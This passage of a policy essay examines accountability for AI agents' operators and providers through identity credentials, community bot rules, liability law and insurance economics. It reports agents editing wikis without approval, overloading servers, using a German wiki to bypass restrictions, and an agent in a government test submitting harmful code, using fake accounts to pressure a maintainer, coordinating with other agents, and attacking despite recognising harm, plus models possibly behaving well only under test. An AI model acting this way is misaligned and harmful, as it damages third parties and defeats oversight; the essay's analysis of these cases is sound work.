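An operator who never enrols in any scheme avoids all of these checks. The people behind MJ Rathbun and the HermeneuticMind account stayed anonymous and would be unlikely to have volunteered for identity checks. TomWikiAssist's operator, Bryan Jacobs, might well have enrolled, since he spoke openly to reporters. With a delegation token, the editors would have known from the agent's first edit whom to contact.

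A community therefore has to decide how to treat agents without credentials. Chan and colleagues recommend that services still admit them, though perhaps with a rate limit. Adler and colleagues expect voluntary credentials to put pressure on operators who don't use them, because once trustworthy operators can easily prove that someone stands behind their agents, people will start to wonder why others don't.

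That pressure works only on agents that are openly identified as agents. An operator who doesn't want to enrol can sign the agent up as a human contributor. To close this gap, a community would have to require a credential from every account, including those of people who have never used an agent.

### Privacy and the power to identify people

Such a requirement would affect people with good reasons to hide their names, such as a Wikipedia editor who writes about a government that jails its critics, or a programmer who contributes to a project their employer disapproves of. Adler and colleagues point out that people may speak less freely if they fear that someone could link their posts to them, even when the technology prevents it.

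Some schemes do put users' privacy at risk. In South and colleagues' design, the identity provider handles every login, so it can track which services a person's agents use. In Chan and colleagues' scheme, the company that issues IDs may keep a database that links them to its users. Hackers could steal that database, and a government could force the company to hand it over. Even an ID with no name attached can reveal a great deal about a user if a long-running agent shows it to every site, much as a tracking cookie does.

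Many people would also be unable to enrol. Adler and colleagues cite figures of about 850 million people without an official identity document and 3.3 billion without an official digital identity for online transactions. A project that accepted only government-backed credentials would turn these people away, however good their work was. An issuer could instead rely on biometrics or on people who vouch for each other, but these methods would still exclude people who object to eye scans or know nobody in the scheme.

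One reply from defenders of identity binding is that a community doesn't need to know who its members are, only that each is a single person. A personhood credential proves only that, so it could protect the Wikipedia editor better than today's checks on network addresses do.

The other reply is that a credential could hide the operator's name unless somebody establishes misconduct. Chan and colleagues suggest something similar, an ID that includes the user's identity in a form that only government authorities can read. They concede that anyone who obtains the information could pass it on.

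No scheme can fully protect the anonymity of credential holders and also allow them to be identified after an offence. If a personhood credential is untraceable, nobody can identify its holder, however serious the offence. Identifying the holder later requires a link between the name and the pseudonym to exist somewhere in the meantime, and that link is vulnerable to theft, error and political pressure.

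The choice also determines who holds power over contributors. With personhood credentials, the issuers decide who is eligible and who gets a replacement. A hostile government could silence its critics by denying them credentials. With delayed disclosure, power lies with whoever keeps the names and whoever decides whether misconduct has occurred. On Wikipedia, a volunteer administrator might make that decision, and a company that had never seen the dispute would then reveal a person's identity based on the administrator's judgment.

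A scheme could divide this power by encrypting the name and splitting the decryption key between, for example, the identity provider and an independent panel, so that neither could identify anyone alone. But the panel would need the time and expertise to judge disputes, which volunteer communities already lack.

Lasting identifiers also make mistakes more harmful. Today, a newcomer whom an administrator wrongly blocks can open another account and behave better, which is against the rules on many sites but sometimes harmless. With a working personhood credential, that person would stay locked out. Adler and colleagues recognise the danger to people who break a rule by accident, and they ask sites to make their rules easy to find. A community that adopts such credentials would also need an appeals process and bans that expire, because otherwise one administrator's error could exclude someone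 for life.

For most bans, proof of uniqueness is enough. A software project doesn't need to know an operator's name to keep a careless agent away. The name matters when somebody has suffered serious harm and wants compensation. A court is then better placed than a maintainer or site administrator to decide whether to reveal it, because a court can hear both sides and order disclosure.

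## Making operators and model providers answer for their agents

Unlike the agent, the person or company operating it remembers past complaints, has money that a court can take, and usually has a reputation to protect. A penalty that reaches the operator can therefore deter misconduct even if the agent remembers nothing, because the operator will supervise the agent more closely to avoid another penalty.

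Holding operators responsible works only if someone can trace the agent to its operator. The community or court also needs a standard of fault, since few people would punish an operator for every mistake an agent makes. The penalty has to be worse for the operator than the supervision that would have prevented the breach, and the operator must have enough control over the agent for supervision to help. If the problem comes from how the provider trained the model, punishing the operator may do little more than make it switch models.

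### What communities ask of operators

Wikipedia had rules for automated editing long before language models could write articles. Anyone who wants to run a bot describes its task in a public request. Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group discuss the request, usually allow a short trial, check the edits, and approve the bot for that task only. Under the site's bot policy, a bot's contributions "remain the responsibility of its operator", who must also repair any damage. The bot's user page has to identify the operator's account so editors know where to complain.

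TomWikiAssist skipped this process, so the editors had to find out who ran it. Gizmodo reports that its operator, Bryan Jacobs, objected to their efforts. Wikipedia's harassment policy gives operators some protection: "Posting another editor's personal information is harassment", unless the editor has already posted it voluntarily.

The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because the bot policy requires an account, not a legal name. Editors may ask which account is responsible for a bot and block the bot if nobody answers, but they may not look up the operator's workplace and post it. An operator who has edited under a pseudonym for ten years has plenty to lose on the site, but one with no other account has nothing to lose there, and the harassment policy forbids the exposure that might worry them.

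In Tom's case, the agent itself named Jacobs as its operator. The harassment policy doesn't make clear whether an agent's post counts as voluntary disclosure by its operator, so editors would be safer asking the operator to confirm the name before they repeat it.

Open-source projects tend to hold whoever submits the code responsible for it. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use AI but requires "a human in the loop". Contributors must read everything a model wrote before asking for a review, and they count as its author. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval. Matplotlib's requirement that a human understand the code has much the same purpose.

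Every change to the Linux kernel carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name and email address. By adding it, the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Under the kernel's guidance on coding assistants, "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags." The person who submits the change must review all AI-generated code, check the licensing, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". A separate "Assisted-by" line records the model's name and version.

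Whoever signs off on a kernel change answers for it, so maintainers don't have to work out whether the person or the model made a mistake. The penalty for a bad change is a familiar one: maintainers stop trusting that person's changes. It should work well on programmers who want to keep contributing to the kernel.

Requiring contributors to sign for their code works less well on people who don't take the signature seriously. Projects don't check identity documents, so an agent could sign with an invented name. A real person can also sign in seconds without reading. Asking contributors to explain their code is a better test, but it takes the maintainer's time, and contributors can get the explanation from a model too.

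### Wikimedia and OpenAI

The Wikimedia Foundation's complaint against OpenAI involves a well-known, well-funded operator. OpenAI also trained the models, so there was no separate model provider to hold responsible.

*Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, read about rogue agents on other sites and had her team search for similar activity on the foundation's platforms. The team found edits that nobody had submitted for bot approval. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying almost all were tests in "sandbox" areas, which ordinary readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to make it fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking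 tool in a similar way.

The traffic probably cost more than the edits. The agents made millions of automated requests and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service for Wikidata, Wikimedia's free database of facts. The Wikimedia Foundation thinks this "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May, during which half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old (Novaknown, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill*, 2026).

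The foundation published a list of the edits but presented its attribution to OpenAI as a belief, and the coverage doesn't explain which clues it relied on. The German wiki that agents filled with posts in June shows what such clues can look like. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that outside researchers found account names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and traced 98.5% of the suspected edits to Microsoft's cloud service. They also found traffic from the service that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages. The researchers would have had less evidence if a careful operator had avoided such names, or if a hobbyist working from home had left much less traffic to analyse.

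OpenAI did not comment when Greig asked about Wikimedia's findings. It later told a Russian state news agency that its continuing investigation had so far not established that its activity affected Wikimedia's services in May, according to РИА Новости's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов со сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026). None of the coverage mentions an apology to Wikimedia, an offer to pay or any other redress. Deckelmann said the foundation was "already paying" for the extra activity in servers and staff time.

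A provider can trace its own agents far more easily than a website can, because the provider has their logs. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of agents' work. The search missed some relevant records, so the company widened it to roughly 481 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found four incidents in all and notified everyone affected. Few volunteer communities could afford a review on this scale. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has put the cost of reviewing its own records at more than $500,000 a day.

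But a provider that finds an incident can keep quiet about it. OpenAI confirmed what had happened on the German wiki only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them not to talk, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company then acknowledged a need for more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). A duty to notify affected sites would help communities more than another request for openness, since communities can't complain about incidents they never learn of.

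### A government test that reached a real project

In the second case, the operator was a public body and the provider was a separate company. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, gave agents a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network but left them connected to the internet. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 wrongly treated a real open-source project as part of the exercise. It submitted harmful code to the project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

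AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. One agent left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents did so. GitHub could remove the accounts, but only AISI could stop the runs that kept using them. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

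AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately turned on internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. It had judged internet access acceptable with weaker models and said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

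| | Wikimedia's complaint | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI | AISI |
| Model provider | OpenAI | Anthropic, for most of the unsanctioned actions |
| Who discovered the activity | The affected site | The operator |
| Operator's response | Said its inquiry had not linked it to the outage | Published its mistakes and tightened its tests |
| Redress | None reported | Notified GitHub and others affected, and helped remove what the agent had left |

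Knowing who operates an agent therefore doesn't guarantee redress. AISI acted without waiting for a penalty, perhaps because it is a public body responsible for safety and had a lot of trust to lose. Wikimedia could publish its findings and ask OpenAI to behave better, but it couldn't make the company pay.

### What the replays found

AISI then tested how much the agent's conduct depended on a misunderstanding. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the agent's summary of its work from just before it submitted the harmful code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They let the model continue from the altered summary in a simulation, and separately asked it whether going ahead would harm anyone.

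After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it carried on in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would hurt real people.

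An operator can't rely on an instruction alone, although a clear one stopped the attack in most samples. The provider is also partly responsible, because AISI didn't train the model to set aside what it knew about the maintainer.

Newer Claude models attacked less. Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks, but it also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this newer OpenAI model attacked more often than two of its predecessors.

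If a scheme judged providers by test results, a provider could earn a good score with a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. Penalties for harm that agents do to real communities would be harder to avoid this way, but they come after the harm is done.

### What the law adds

Most legal systems do not let a victim sue an AI agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways that nobody anticipated. Victims therefore have to bring claims against the operator, the provider or both.

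A victim would usually sue for negligence, and would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Courts have had little chance to decide what reasonable care means for an agent that runs unattended. It might include reading what the agent publishes, limiting its tools, or being reachable when somebody complains. The operator of the matplotlib agent apparently did little of this, but Shambaugh would have had to identify the operator before suing.

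A company can't easily escape liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it.

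Wikimedia's main difficulty would be proving causation. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that unwanted electronic messages are not a trespass unless they damage a computer system or impair its functioning. Timed-out queries look like impairment, but Wikimedia has said only that OpenAI's traffic may have contributed to them, and a court would need stronger evidence.

Two US lawsuits involve similar questions. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, alleging that OpenAI violated California's hacking law. Bot Mutiny listed the case in October 2026, and no outcome is known. In the other case, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shops for customers. In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred the browser from customers' Amazon accounts, reasoning that a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's.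 An appeals court soon put that order on hold. If the judge's reasoning is upheld, an operator's permission will not entitle an agent to use a site whose owner has told it to leave.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on deployers, its term for those who use an AI system professionally. Deployers of "high-risk" systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these duties for most such systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The high-risk list covers areas such as hiring and credit, so an agent that edits an encyclopedia or submits code would normally fall outside it. The Act also exempts personal, non-professional use, which includes many hobbyists' use.

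The Act mainly sets rules for regulators to enforce and does little to compensate victims. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to sue, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who supports a new attempt. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, will apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defects without proof of negligence. However, only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover a foundation's server bills or a volunteer's lost time.

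At a hearing in autumn 2026, US senators from both parties suggested that AI companies should pay for the damage their agents cause, Greig reports. Representative Lori Trahan then proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It was still a discussion draft in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and neither proposal is law.

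### Operators who cannot or will not pay

Even strict laws don't deter an operator who has no money to lose. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for the harm they might cause take too little care, because any loss beyond what they own falls on someone else. An operator who can hide has a similar reason to be careless.

Suppose that supervising an agent costs c a year and lowers the annual chance of serious harm from p₀ to p₁. The harm is H, the operator can pay at most W, and q is the chance that the victim traces the operator and wins. An operator who cares only about money will supervise the agent when

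q × (p₀ − p₁) × min(H, W) > c

Supervision that costs $400 and cuts the yearly risk of a $50,000 harm from 3% to 1% prevents $1,000 of expected harm a year, so it is well worth having. Most operators in the table would disagree. All figures are illustrative.

| Operator | Chance of being held liable (q) | Can pay (W) | Expected saving from supervision | Supervises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known company | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
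| Known student | 100% | $10,000 | $200 | No |
| Hidden company | 25% | $1,000,000 | $250 | No |
| Hidden student | 25% | $10,000 | $50 | No |

Raising the penalty above $80,000 would persuade the hidden company to supervise its agent, but it would make no difference to either student, because they can't pay more than they own.

Compulsory insurance works better when operators are poor. An insurer that covered the whole harm would expect to pay $1,500 a year for an unsupervised agent and $500 for a supervised one. If it set its premiums to match, supervision would save every operator, including the student, $1,000 a year. Because an operator could take the discount and leave the agent unsupervised, the insurer would have to check for supervision, for instance by requiring a person to approve whatever the agent publishes.

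The known student would not buy this insurance by choice, because the premium and the supervision would cost her at least $900, and without insurance she expects to lose only $300 a year (3% of her $10,000). So someone would have to make insurance a condition of running an agent or opening an account for one. Cover may also be hard to find, since Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

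A deposit suits small and frequent breaches better. The deposit would have to be more than $20,000 to make the student supervise her agent against the $50,000 harm. But suppose an unsupervised agent wastes a reviewer's time in 30% of its submissions, a supervised one does so in 10%, and supervision costs $5 per submission. A deposit of just over $25 would then be enough to make the operator supervise the agent, if the operator lost it whenever the reviewer found the work careless.

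The model provider could also pay the victim and recover the money from its customer, much as a card company handles a disputed purchase. The provider has more money than most operators and often knows who they are. Being liable would give it good reason to watch for trouble and close careless customers' accounts. This doesn't cover operators who run a publicly available model on their own computers. It also gets complicated when an agent switches between several providers, as the matplotlib agent did.

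### Registering and punishing the agent itself

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes giving agents their own legal status. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. A court could hold an agent to its contracts or seize its funds even if the agent had no right to vote and no one had decided whether it was conscious.

To use such a scheme, a community would need a public register that listed each agent's assets and an address for complaints. An authority could take money from a registered agent or suspend its registration, and websites could refuse unregistered agents. Like the seizure of ships under maritime law, the scheme is most attractive when the owner is out of reach.

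The standard objection, raised in *Of, for, and by the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017), is that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. An owner might register twenty agents with $100 each and withdraw their earnings every night. If one of them caused $50,000 of harm, the victim would get $100, and the other nineteen would keep working.

Defenders can reply that companies already allow this kind of abuse and that the law has remedies for it. Regulators can require a minimum amount of capital or insurance, and courts can make the owners of a sham company pay its debts themselves. These remedies would probably work for agents too, but they all depend on somebody knowing who the owner is. The scheme therefore offers less in the case that best justifies it, when nobody can find the agent's owner.

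Seizing an agent's money also compensates the victim more reliably than it deters the agent, since an agent like Anchor may not care about its funds. A registered agent's assets therefore seem useful as a first source of payment, if the operator remains liable for the rest.

### Conduct that nobody ordered

Many operators could fairly say they never told their agents to do anything wrong. AISI wanted its agents to solve an exercise, and Jacobs wanted to fill gaps in Wikipedia. Two operators might take the same precautions with the same model, and only one might be unlucky enough to have an agent harass a stranger. It seems harsh to punish only the unlucky one.

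But the person affected by an agent did not choose to run it and gets nothing from it. AI Weirdness argues that anyone who lets an unsupervised agent interact with other people risks annoying or harassing them, and finds this worse when the operator calls it a "social experiment". In an interview that Greig mentions, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that people should accept some harm in return for the technology's benefits. A reader who agrees with him might still ask why Wikipedia's donors should pay for that harm.

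Foreseeability is also a matter of degree. Negligence law generally asks whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. AISI did not anticipate fake accounts, but it knew that its agents were built for hacking and that it had given them an open connection and no filters. After the incidents of 2026, an operator who does the same would struggle to argue that such harm was unforeseeable.

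Communities could treat operators the way the old common-law rule treated dog owners. An owner was often not liable for a dog's first bite, but was liable for the next one because they then knew what the dog was like. Similarly, a first complaint would put the operator on notice, and a second breach of the same kind would count as the operator's fault, whether or not the agent remembered the first. Operators would then be responsible for dealing with their agents' poor memory. The rule is too lenient for serious harm, where the first victim also deserves compensation.

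The standard of fault should also depend on the sanction. A project can close an agent's submissions without showing that anyone was careless, since it only needs to stop the nuisance. Before it bans the operator personally, it should have evidence that the operator ignored a warning or broke a clear rule. A demand for thousands of dollars should go through a court, and whoever faces it should have a chance to reply.

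When the operator and provider are different, it makes sense to hold each responsible for what it could have prevented. AISI controlled the internet connection and the monitoring, and Anthropic controlled the training. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated itself, an outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration gave the models internet access after they had been told they had none. A maintainer can't be expected to divide the blame among three organisations. It would be fairer to let the victim recover the full cost of the damage from any organisation that was at fault, and let those organisations divide the cost among themselves.
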